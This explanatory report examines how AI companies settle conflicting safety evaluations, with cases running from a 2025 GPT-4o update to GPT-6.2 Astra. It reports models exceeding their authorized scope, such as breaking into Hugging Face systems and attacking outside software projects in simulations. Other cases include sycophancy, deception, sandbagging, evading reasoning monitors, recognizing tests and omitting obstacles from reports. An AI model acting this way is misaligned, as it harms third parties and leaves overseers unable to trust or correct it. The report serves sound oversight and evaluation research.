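# How organizations settle disputes when internal safety evaluations contradict each other

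## Safety evaluations and the decisions they inform

A safety evaluation tests whether an AI model could cause serious harm, or whether the protections around it work. The companies that build the most capable models run dozens of these tests before a release. Several teams share the work and use different methods, so their results can conflict. One test may suggest that a model could help a novice grow a dangerous virus, while another suggests that it could not. Someone at the company then has to decide whether to release the model, and with what restrictions. Medicines regulators, nuclear regulators and space agencies have had procedures for such conflicts for decades, and AI companies began publishing theirs in 2023.

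### The kinds of evaluation

Most tests of dangerous skills are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, regardless of what it tends to do. Usually a program poses a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the company's Astra model, includes a typical one. Virologists wrote 322 questions about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong, and the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false ones. Human virologists averaged 22.1%. OpenAI set its indicative threshold, a score fixed in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a dangerous level, at 31%, which is roughly what an expert at the 80th percentile scores. Astra scored 55.78%.

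A capability score depends heavily on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Models are trained to refuse some dangerous questions, and a refusal looks like a wrong answer. OpenAI therefore also computes a score that counts refusals as correct, and it runs a "helpful-only" version of the model on its most sensitive biology tests. The company still calls its results a lower bound, since better prompts, more computing time or further training might reveal more ability.

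In red-teaming, experts try to provoke harmful behavior from a model. They can find failures that nobody thought to write a question about, but it is hard to estimate from their examples how often those failures occur. An uplift trial comes closer to measuring what a company wants to know. It compares how well one group does a task with the model and how well another does it with only ordinary resources. In biology, a trial can take weeks of laboratory work, so companies run few of them and rely on question sets in between.

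Alignment evaluations measure how a model tends to behave, such as whether it deceives people or exceeds its instructions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents working on a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built "honeypot" tests from the hardest tasks in that test to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of doing its assignment. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 56% of runs without production safeguards, and Astra in none.

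A safeguard evaluation measures whether protections such as refusals and filters prevent misuse. On one set of prompts designed to trick models into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol 59%. OpenAI also runs a stricter version, in which an attacker gets *n* attempts and the model passes only if it withstands all of them. If a model resists each attempt with probability 0.99, and the attempts are independent, it resists a hundred in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Two teams could therefore correctly report 99% and 37% for the same model if one allowed a single attempt and the other allowed a hundred.

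A different part of the company runs product experiments, also called A/B tests. Product staff give randomly chosen users different versions of a model and compare how those users rate the answers and whether they come back. Unlike the other tests, these experiments have very large samples and real users. But they mostly measure whether people like the model, and people can like an answer that is bad for them.

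Companies divide this work differently and often change the arrangement. Typically one group tests for catastrophic capabilities, another studies alignment, another builds and attacks the safeguards, and product teams run the user experiments. At OpenAI, a team called Preparedness long handled the tests for catastrophic capabilities. A spokesperson told Constantin (*OpenAI preparedness team*, 2026) that separate research leaders now cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to the head of safety. Outside testers also contribute results, and for Astra they included SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, and Irregular, a security laboratory.

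### Frameworks and thresholds

A frontier safety framework is a company's published policy on which risks it tests for, what results require safeguards, and who decides. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, counts twelve companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR compared the early policies and found shared commitments to test at set times, to elicit a model's full capabilities, and to halt development if dangerous abilities emerge before safeguards are in place. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

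Capability thresholds are central to a framework. Each is a level of dangerous ability that calls for stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two for each risk it tracks, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known severe threats. It reaches Critical if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can carry out the whole engineering cycle without a human. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a High model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, and a Critical model must also have the safeguards in place during development.

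These thresholds describe what could happen in the world, which no test measures directly. Evaluators use a quiz about failed experiments, for example, as a proxy for whether a novice could make a pathogen. Anthropic concedes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and it asks for strong arguments instead of fixed scores. Assessing those arguments takes judgment, so people can disagree about whether a model has passed.

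OpenAI's four tests for the High threshold in biology show how much room there can be even with fixed scores.

| Test | Content | Indicative threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 multiple-choice questions, some with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% |
| ProtocolQA | 108 open questions on published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% |
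| Tacit knowledge | 60 multiple-choice questions on hands-on know-how | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 open questions on unpublished protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% |

Astra passes two of the four thresholds on its plain scores, and three if refusals count as correct. ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench test much the same skill, and their thresholds are set at the same expert percentile, yet Astra scores below one threshold and above the other. OpenAI suspects that two of the three tests Astra passed may have become too easy to be informative. The company still treated the model as High as a precaution, and added that laboratory uplift studies might eventually change that conclusion.

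### One model from test to release

Astra's cybersecurity results went through a longer process, and OpenAI published more of it than companies usually do. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 7, 2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical capability. In cybersecurity, Critical means that a model can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a high-level goal. OpenAI had not shown that Astra could do either, but the doubt was enough for it to pause internal uses of the model that did not yet meet stricter security rules.

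Testers then had to check whether the alarming scores reflected real ability. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine of the Chrome browser, but these flaws were public and may have been in its training data. On one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw and succeeded by using a different published flaw that it recalled. OpenAI therefore built a new set of 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. Astra still far outperformed Sol, and it also found two previously unknown flaws.

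The company's own security experts also had Astra try to attack a hardened browser and an operating system, supervising it without giving it any ideas. Astra produced a working browser attack after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that this browser build lacked some of the protections in the public version, so they had Astra adapt the attack, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke the operating system's defenses within 12 hours.

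Irregular's results were more mixed. Astra solved 86 of Irregular's 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Different test conditions may explain the apparent contradiction with the experts' findings on the point that defines the threshold. OpenAI's experts gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, while Irregular worked without access to the public internet, and the targets may also have differed. OpenAI published both findings and concluded that Astra meets the Critical threshold.

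OpenAI presents test results to its decision-makers in two documents. The Capabilities Report covers whether the model has crossed a threshold, and the Safeguards Report covers how the protections work and how well they performed. According to OpenAI's account of its 2025 framework, an internal committee of company leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), reviews both reports, assesses the remaining risk, and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy. The company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. (At Anthropic, the chief executive and one designated officer make the final decision; a later section compares the companies' decision rules.) OpenAI's process may change, since Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that a new version of the framework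 was on the way.

On September 1 OpenAI announced that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. It released the model two days later, but at first only a small group of testers could use the most advanced hacking functions. Release thus involved several decisions: whether staff could go on training the model, whether they could use it inside the company, who outside could have it, and with which functions. Internal use could not begin until alignment tests had good results, so a dispute about a result could delay work long before any customer saw the model.

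### Why test results transfer poorly to real use

All of these decisions assume that behavior in a test predicts behavior afterwards, and that assumption has become weaker. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has grown harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests. Dangerous abilities could therefore go unnoticed. They also describe performance as "jagged", with leading systems failing at some simple tasks while managing much harder ones, so a score on one task predicts performance on similar tasks less well than one would hope.

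The Astra tests contain small examples of both problems. In a protein design test, the model had to pick out the candidates that really bind to a target, without being told how many there were. Some interim versions inferred that there was exactly one because a variable name in the test environment contained "single_true". OpenAI is retiring that test. The alignment results are harder to interpret. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra was better at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there, and monitors that read this reasoning are one of the main ways to catch misbehavior. Astra may therefore have drawn fewer flags because it behaved better or because its misbehavior was harder to detect. OpenAI takes the first view and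 stresses that the evasion appeared mostly when testers had told the model to evade. That reading is reasonable, though someone could accept all of OpenAI's figures and still be less reassured.

Bengio and colleagues write that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing "could not rule out" that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

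### Three kinds of dispute

People who disagree about a release may be disagreeing about different things. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) describes how standard risk management separates risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, from risk evaluation, which decides whether that much risk is acceptable. Disputes about the estimate need to be divided further, into those where the test results differ and those where the results agree but people still estimate the risk differently. The examples here are invented.

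Sometimes the results themselves differ. For example, a capability team might find that a model correctly answers 70% of questions about a laboratory procedure, well above the experts' score, while an uplift trial finds that novices with the model do no better in the lab than novices with a search engine. The teams can start by checking whether they tested the same version of the model and the same skill, and they may be able to run another test.

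Sometimes people accept the same results but interpret them differently. For example, a model might get around a permission block three times in 1,000 simulated office tasks. An alignment researcher thinks this is a general habit that will show up more often as tasks get longer, while an engineer blames an ambiguous instruction. Running the 1,000 tasks again would probably produce about three more cases and the same disagreement. The researcher and the engineer need a test on which their explanations predict different results.

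Sometimes people agree on what the evaluations show but disagree about how much risk is acceptable. Suppose everyone agrees that a determined attacker will get past the filters about once in 200 tries. One executive would release the model because rival products are no safer and this one will help many people. Another would wait two months for better filters. No evaluation can settle this disagreement, so it matters who has the authority to decide and what the framework commits the company to.

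Real disputes mix these kinds of disagreement, and people have reasons to present one as another. Attacking a colleague's method is easier than admitting to wanting to ship, and asking for another test is easier than admitting that no result would be reassuring enough.

### What the public record leaves out

Almost everything outsiders know about such disputes comes from system cards, company post-mortems, letters by former staff and press reports, each of which is biased in its own way.

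A company writes the system card for a model it has already decided to release, so the card gives the reasons for that decision and rarely includes any arguments against it. OpenAI used "we" throughout its August 7 and September 1 announcements about Astra and did not mention the SAG's recommendation or any dissent. Companies also revise cards after publication. Within four weeks of publishing the Astra card, OpenAI had corrected a set of health scores from a misconfigured test, removed a comparison chart it thought confusing, and added that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability. Dissent can also go unpublished at Anthropic. Staff criticism of a draft risk report goes to the chief executive, the board and the trust that elects most of the board, but the company's promise to publish covers only the report, with redactions.

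Post-mortems, which companies write after something goes wrong, can be franker about who knew what. But companies write them with customers and courts in mind, and mostly about failures that were already public. They rarely cover disputes that ended well, or that ended badly without anyone outside the company noticing.

Letters by former staff are the most likely place to find the losing side's view of a dispute. These former employees saw part of the process, often left because they lost the argument, and may owe the company confidentiality. Some may also have signed non-disparagement agreements. Anthropic has promised not to use such agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns.

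Press reports give more detail about what happens inside companies, but often rely on sources whom readers cannot assess. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team. OpenAI denied this, and The Next Web, which had repeated the story, added an update saying it should have asked the company for comment first. Constantin notes in the update that, according to both accounts, senior staff in existing teams had taken over areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The accounts differ on whether that means the team no longer exists.

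## Cases where evaluations at AI companies disagreed

Public records are detailed enough to trace six release decisions between April 2025 and November 2026 from test results to outcome. OpenAI made four of them and Anthropic made two. In the earliest, the scores were good but testers were uneasy, and OpenAI went ahead with the release based on the scores.

### GPT-4o, April 2025

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a ChatGPT model. ChatGPT then had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI withdrew it within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on May 2, explains how the update had passed review.

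OpenAI checked the update in four ways. Automated tests covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Safety evaluations mostly measured what a malicious user could get out of the model and how it answered questions on subjects such as suicide and health. Experienced staff talked to the model, which OpenAI informally calls a "vibe check". A small number of users tried it in an A/B test. A bad safety evaluation could block a launch, but OpenAI used its tests for deception and hallucination more to track progress than to block launches.

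The automated tests generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version, but some expert testers thought the model's behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gives no scores for any of these evaluations. The testers did not identify the problem as sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed that risk for some time but had not asked them to look for it, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. No test in the launch process measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems such as emotional reliance.

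OpenAI had to choose between favorable numbers and a vague objection. It launched because of the positive signals from users, and now says this was the wrong call.

The A/B test results were weaker evidence than they seemed. The update added a reward signal, a score that training pushes a model to increase, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this signal helped cause the sycophancy, since users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. The A/B test measured the same kind of ratings, among other things. Because OpenAI had trained the model partly to improve these ratings, a good result was likely whether or not the model had become sycophantic, so it should have done little to answer the testers' doubts.

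The update combined several changes, including better use of memory and fresher data. Testing them separately did not help either, because each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The rollout finished on Friday, April 25, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

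OpenAI then changed its launch rules to require explicit approval of a model's behavior before each launch. Problems with deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch. The company committed to blocking launches based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before deployment, to give hands-on testing more weight, and in some cases to let volunteers try a model early.

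These rules allow a tester's unease to stop a launch, but they don't specify how strong or widely shared it must be, which is hard to determine from one case. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and in its account it doesn't mention how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out to be fine. If they often had, blocking every such launch would hold back many good updates, and the decision to go ahead in April would be more understandable.

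### Claude Opus 4, May 2025

A month later, Anthropic had to decide what to do about a model whose test results were inconclusive. Its framework grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASL). Anthropic had released every earlier model under ASL-2. Those protections included training the model to refuse dangerous requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and basic defenses against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that training produces). ASL-3 required protections that could withstand sophisticated non-state attackers.

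Anthropic's biology tests for Claude Opus 4 included an uplift trial, described in the model's system card. Participants wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon, and graders scored the plans. People with only the internet averaged 25%, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63%, so the model clearly helped. But a better plan may not lead to a weapon, because much of the difficulty lies in the laboratory work, which the trial did not test.

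Anthropic's staff could not say either that Opus 4 had crossed the capability threshold or that it was safely below. When Anthropic released the model, it wrote that it had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 required ASL-3 protections, but it applied them anyway. Its policy required these stronger protections if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not yet established that the model was far enough below it.

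The tests did not settle how dangerous the model was, but under the policy, the decision depended on whether the company had ruled the danger out. A biologist who found the trial alarming and one who thought it proved little about real weapons could both accept that the company had not done so.

Preparation also made the cautious choice easier. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun building the safeguards before it needed them. Its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not require ASL-3, but Anthropic expected that a model in the near future might. If the safeguards had not been ready, an unclear result would have meant delaying the release, and the staff who doubted the danger would have had more reason to argue. (Apollo Research's findings about an early version of Opus 4 raised a separate issue, about deception.)

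### Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026

Anthropic had a different problem with another threshold, for AI research, when it evaluated Claude Opus 4.6. The company wanted to know whether the model could do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, but Opus 4.6 scored near the maximum on most of its automated tests of research tasks. Anthropic acknowledged in the model's system card that such tests could no longer help rule the capability out. A model could score that high even if it could do the test tasks but not the job.

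Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its own staff. It asked them whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given better tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through long tasks). None thought it could, and Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

Asking these people made sense because they knew the job and had used the model for real work, with the ambiguity and changes of plan that a benchmark leaves out. But 16 is a small sample. Even if Anthropic had chosen them at random, and 17% of its staff believed that the model could replace a researcher, there would be about a 5% chance that none of the 16 held that belief (0.83¹⁶ ≈ 0.05).

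A larger survey would not remove the other weaknesses. The respondents worked for the company that wanted to release the model, and a "yes" from them could have meant stricter requirements. They were also forecasting what three months of engineering would achieve. People who use a model every day may judge its current abilities well but misjudge what it could do with better tools.

The survey replaced the automated tests more than it outweighed them. High scores on those tests were at least compatible with a dangerous level of ability, and Anthropic had no harder automated test that could show otherwise. A company can then build a new test, as OpenAI did when Astra got a perfect score on known browser flaws, or treat the model as having crossed the threshold, as Anthropic did with Opus 4. Asking the staff is much quicker than building a test, but it is the least cautious of the three options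 because a release can then depend on an opinion that outsiders cannot check.

### GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026

With GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI had to settle one dispute about what the model could do and another about how it tended to behave.

OpenAI rated Astra Critical in cybersecurity after its own experts saw it break into hardened targets, although Irregular had seen no such success. When teams disagree about a model's capability, a success usually counts for more than a failure, because a single working attack shows that the ability exists. A failure might only mean that the model had worse tools or too little time.

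Later evidence fits OpenAI's rating. In December, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) described tests by the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government research body. The institute had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. Its design had passed a security review, and it had no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models solved it with their safeguards off. A company network differs from the hardened critical systems in OpenAI's definition, but the result weakens the argument that Astra succeeds only against targets that someone has made easy.

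OpenAI was already holding back some work when it announced the Critical rating on September 1. After the Hugging Face break-in, in which Astra was not involved, the company paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks, including part of Astra's. OpenAI reports that it paused some larger training runs for later versions for longer and restarted the main one on August 28. Some smaller experiments were still on hold when it announced the rating. After Astra passed the alignment tests required for internal use, OpenAI still restricted it for a period before letting most staff use it as a coding agent.

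The dispute about Astra's behavior was harder to settle. Astra did extremely well on OpenAI's alignment tests. In the honeypot test based on the Hugging Face incident, it never went beyond its authorized target. At launch, OpenAI said GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, two days after reporting 56% on what appears to be a version of the same test. In another test, after an automatic check refused one of its commands, Astra never used a badly configured setting that would have let it get around the refusal.

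Other tests gave OpenAI less reason for confidence. When testers told Astra to do badly on an evaluation on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, it did so undetected. When they asked it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls for ways of checking alignment that do not depend on reading a model's reasoning. But it also reports no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside ordinary text, which suggests that evasion may be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

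OpenAI gave more weight to Astra's good behavior than to the weaker monitoring. It regards a model's alignment as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. At least one of its researchers, who works on monitoring, was less comfortable and said publicly that Astra might be holding back on safety-related tasks, according to the newsletter Transformer. OpenAI concedes in its system card that it would probably fail to catch a model that covertly held back. That matters for the alignment tests too, because a model that can hide poor effort on one evaluation may be able to hide bad behavior on another. OpenAI had no evidence that Astra had covertly held back without being instructed to.

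OpenAI released Astra on September 3, with an automatic monitor on every external task in which the model uses tools. The monitor reads the model's reasoning and actions and can stop a task. OpenAI accepted that this would take significant computing power and warned that it would sometimes interrupt legitimate work. The monitor responds to the concern about alignment, but it relies partly on the model's written reasoning, which Astra had become better at controlling.

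Then, on September 28, the British institute published results that suggested the opposite. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes tests that the institute ran before the release. It gave models a cybersecurity evaluation and measured how often they attacked simulated open-source software projects that were not part of the task. Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs (Constantin, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*, 2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the still older GPT-5.5 never did in a smaller set of tests.

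| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: went beyond the authorized target | 48% (56% in the earlier announcement) | 0% |
| AISI: completed an attack outside the task | 6.3% | 29.2% |

The two tests give opposite results on which model is safer, which is more surprising than a difference in rates alone. Astra looks like a large improvement on Sol in OpenAI's test, but several times worse in the institute's.

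Safeguards probably do not explain the difference, since the institute had turned off the filters that block cyberattacks and OpenAI's figures also describe the models without production safeguards. The test situations differed more. OpenAI's honeypots were in the systems around the test, while the institute watched for attacks on outside projects. A model could learn to avoid one kind of target without learning the general rule. OpenAI had strengthened its alignment training after the Hugging Face incident, so a test modeled on the incident may have been closer to Astra's training. On September 9, OpenAI revised the system card to clarify how that test relates to training and which of its alignment tests it had built afterwards.

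Clearer instructions also greatly reduced attacks. The institute took the ten scenarios that most often led to attacks and told Astra more plainly that anything not listed was out of scope. Full attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49, or about 8%. Ambiguity may have caused most of the problem, but Astra still sometimes attacked after an explicit warning. Constantin writes that Astra often asked for permission beforehand and received only an automated message telling it to use its best judgment. Astra sometimes took that as a yes, even after noting that no human had written it.

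The institute also warned that Astra may have acted differently because it recognized the simulation. If a model thinks nothing is real, its attacks may reveal little about what it would do to a real project. Robert Kirk, who leads the institute's alignment red team, still found the behavior concerning. He pointed out that the model was uncertain whether it was in a simulation, and that it attacked even targets it had described as real. Astra could equally have behaved well in OpenAI's tests because it recognized them as tests.

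On this evidence, OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol holds for the situations OpenAI tested but is too broad as a general statement.

### GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, September and November 2026

On the day the institute published its results, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions to get a task done. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which covered staying within its authorized scope and reporting what it had done. *OpenAI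 reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the model did not meet safety standards.

The known conflict in this case was between the alignment results and the launch plan, and possibly no test favored release. The launch mattered to OpenAI, which had expected the model to power ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. News of the cancellation came out the day before the company's developer conference, and Jackson notes that some users were already promising to switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson also addresses the suspicion that OpenAI canceled a "dangerous" model to attract attention, answering that OpenAI would have known investors were reacting badly to such news. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI had promised to let bad behavior block a launch, and the decision also fits that promise.

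Jackson approves of the cancellation but objects that OpenAI could make the decision alone, when it had strong financial reasons to decide the other way and its competitors might not be as careful. The public also had little information with which to check the decision. Jain described the direction of the results, but the press accounts do not include scores that would show how much worse the model was, or what score would have been good enough. OpenAI said it would keep the same base model for later versions and work on the failings.

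GPT-6.2 Astra followed on November 17, with mixed results. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers it and a smaller model, GPT-6.2 Sol, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the findings in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Both models performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but they more often left out obstacles they knew about when reporting on their work. They were also less resistant to prompts designed to trick them, which OpenAI partly fixed by adjusting what they refuse. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests, and in some tests it was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

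OpenAI rated both models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry. It also rated GPT-6.2 Astra High in AI self-improvement, making it the first model with that rating that the company had released to the public. OpenAI judged that its safeguards, the strongest it had applied so far, were enough.

Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of system cards, credits OpenAI with reporting these findings plainly but reads them more pessimistically. Mowshowitz thinks similar alignment scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because good results become less reliable as models get better at recognizing tests, and the same tendencies can do more harm in more capable models. Scores on the biology tests for the High threshold had also fallen slightly, and Mowshowitz wondered whether the model was sandbagging, though more out of general concern than because of those scores.

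OpenAI's own finding that evaluation awareness had increased gives this argument some support. But the argument is hard to test, because almost any result can support the pessimistic reading if equal scores count as a decline and lower capability scores count as possible sandbagging. OpenAI's reading also has a weakness, since it takes the alignment scores more or less at face value despite OpenAI's own evidence that they have become less trustworthy.

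OpenAI canceled GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it did worse than its predecessor at reporting its actions, but released GPT-6.2 Astra although it did worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting obstacles. The company's launch announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), says that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, and that added instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions. So GPT-6.1 Astra may have failed on both scope and honesty, while GPT-6.2 Astra had only the milder problem, with a partial remedy. GPT-6.2 Astra's decline in reporting may also have been smaller. Without scores for both models on the same tests, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI applied the same standard in September and November.

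The standard also seems to depend heavily on comparison with the previous model. The comparison helps detect when something has gone wrong in training, but if the previous model had a serious problem, a new model with the same problem can match it. GPT-6.2 Astra's alignment results looked acceptable partly because they resembled those of GPT-6 Astra, which had attacked outside projects in 29.2% of the British institute's runs.

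### Which evidence prevailed

| Decision | Evidence for going ahead | Evidence for caution | What prevailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o update | Automated tests, A/B test | Some expert testers' impressions | User data; OpenAI reversed the decision within days |
| Claude Opus 4 | No proof that the model had crossed the threshold | Biology results that could not rule it out | The doubt, because the policy required stronger safeguards |
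| Claude Opus 4.6 | Survey of 16 staff | Automated tests near their ceiling | The survey |
| GPT-6 Astra, cyber rating | Irregular's failed attacks on hardened targets | Successful attacks in OpenAI's expert-led tests | The successful attacks |
| GPT-6 Astra, release | OpenAI's alignment tests | Weaker monitoring | The alignment tests, with added monitoring |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | The planned October launch | Poor results on scope and reporting | The poor alignment results |
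| GPT-6.2 Astra | Alignment scores similar to GPT-6 Astra's | More omissions, evaluation awareness and evasion | The similar scores, with added safeguards |

No single kind of evidence decided every case. Quantitative results outweighed expert judgment in the GPT-4o case, while expert judgment replaced them for Opus 4.6. Doubt led to stronger safeguards for Opus 4, as a written rule said it should, but doubts about monitoring did not stop GPT-6 Astra from going ahead.

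These cases come from two companies and are not a random sample. The GPT-4o dispute became public because millions of people saw the release go wrong. Most of the others became public because the companies chose to publish test results or talk to the press. The cases therefore cannot show how often evaluations conflict inside AI companies, or how often the more cautious side wins.

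## Checking whether two results really conflict

OpenAI and the AI Security Institute ranked GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol in opposite orders, but their tests gave the models different targets to attack, so both results may be correct. Before teams argue over which result to believe, they should check whether the two tests measured the same thing and whether the difference between the results is bigger than chance would produce.

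The checks below run roughly from quickest to slowest. Looking up which version of a model each team tested may take minutes, while running several hundred more trials may take weeks.

| Check | What to compare | What a mismatch implies |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact version, not just the name | Each result describes only its own version, so the earlier test needs repeating on the version due for release |
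| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters and monitors, on or off | One result may concern the model's ability and the other its protections |
| Elicitation effort | Prompts, tools, attempts, computing time, skill of the user | The lower score is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability |
| Assumed attacker | Expertise, time, money, equipment | The results bear on different threats, and perhaps on different capability thresholds |
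| Question | The task, and the outcome that counts as success | Neither result refutes the other |
| Pass mark | The required score, the scoring rule, the grader | The teams should rescore both sets of raw results in the same way |
| Number of trials | Sample sizes and margins of error | The gap may be chance |

Finding a mismatch in how two teams ran their tests does not prove that it caused their results to differ. The teams may have used different versions and different prompts, and they can separate the effects only by repeating a test with one condition changed.

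### Model version and safeguards

A company may keep training a model while testers examine it, so one model name can cover many versions. Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, to examine an early version. Apollo found that this version engaged in strategic deception more than any other leading model it had studied. In some tests the model forged legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms, though Apollo thought none of this would have worked in practice. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy this version, even internally.

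Anthropic published that advice and released a later version. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the early version was far too willing to follow harmful system prompts. Anthropic found that it had accidentally left the only dataset containing such prompts out of training, but it doubts that this was the sole cause. Most of Apollo's tests told the model to pursue some goal "at any cost", so a model that deferred too much to its instructions would have done badly on them. Anthropic considered the scenarios artificial, but still found the increase over Claude Sonnet 3.7 highly concerning.

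Apollo could therefore be right about the early version and Anthropic about the final one. But Anthropic had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It relied on its own similar scenarios, which suggested that the model now behaved roughly like others already in use. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum thread *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* called it strange to commission such a test, receive such a warning and not bring Apollo back, but thought it far worse that other companies neither admitted such risks nor took reasonable precautions. The criticism of Anthropic seems fair because, although the difference in versions is a good explanation, repeating Apollo's tests was the obvious way to check it.

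Anthropic had a simpler way to handle different versions of a model in capability evaluations. Some versions did better on biology and others on hacking or autonomous work, so the company gave its decision-makers the scores achieved by any version it had tested. That makes sense for abilities, which a slightly different version may well share, but less so for behavior, which further training is often meant to change.

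Two teams can also test the same version with different safeguards. On a set of malicious coding tests, Opus 4 earned a safety score of 88% without safeguards and close to 100% with them. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that seeing only one of these figures would be misleading. Tests without safeguards estimate what an attacker could do after bypassing them or stealing the model, while tests with safeguards show how well the safeguards hold.

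A test of a model's dangerous abilities and a test of its refusals can support different conclusions about its safety without conflicting. If a model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, Bowen and colleagues think a company may be able to offer it through a service it controls, but should not publish the weights. A model that lacks the abilities but readily complies with dangerous requests may be safe to release, though the company needs better refusals before it builds a more capable one.

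*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), by the same researchers, applies this to real models. The researchers could not test OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 with their safeguards off, so they used chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. Both models answered 70–75% correctly. When the researchers turned the questions into the kind of request someone making a chemical weapon might send, GPT-4o complied with half of them and o1 with under 15%. A team testing refusals would therefore call o1 much safer, even though a team testing knowledge would call the two models equally worrying.

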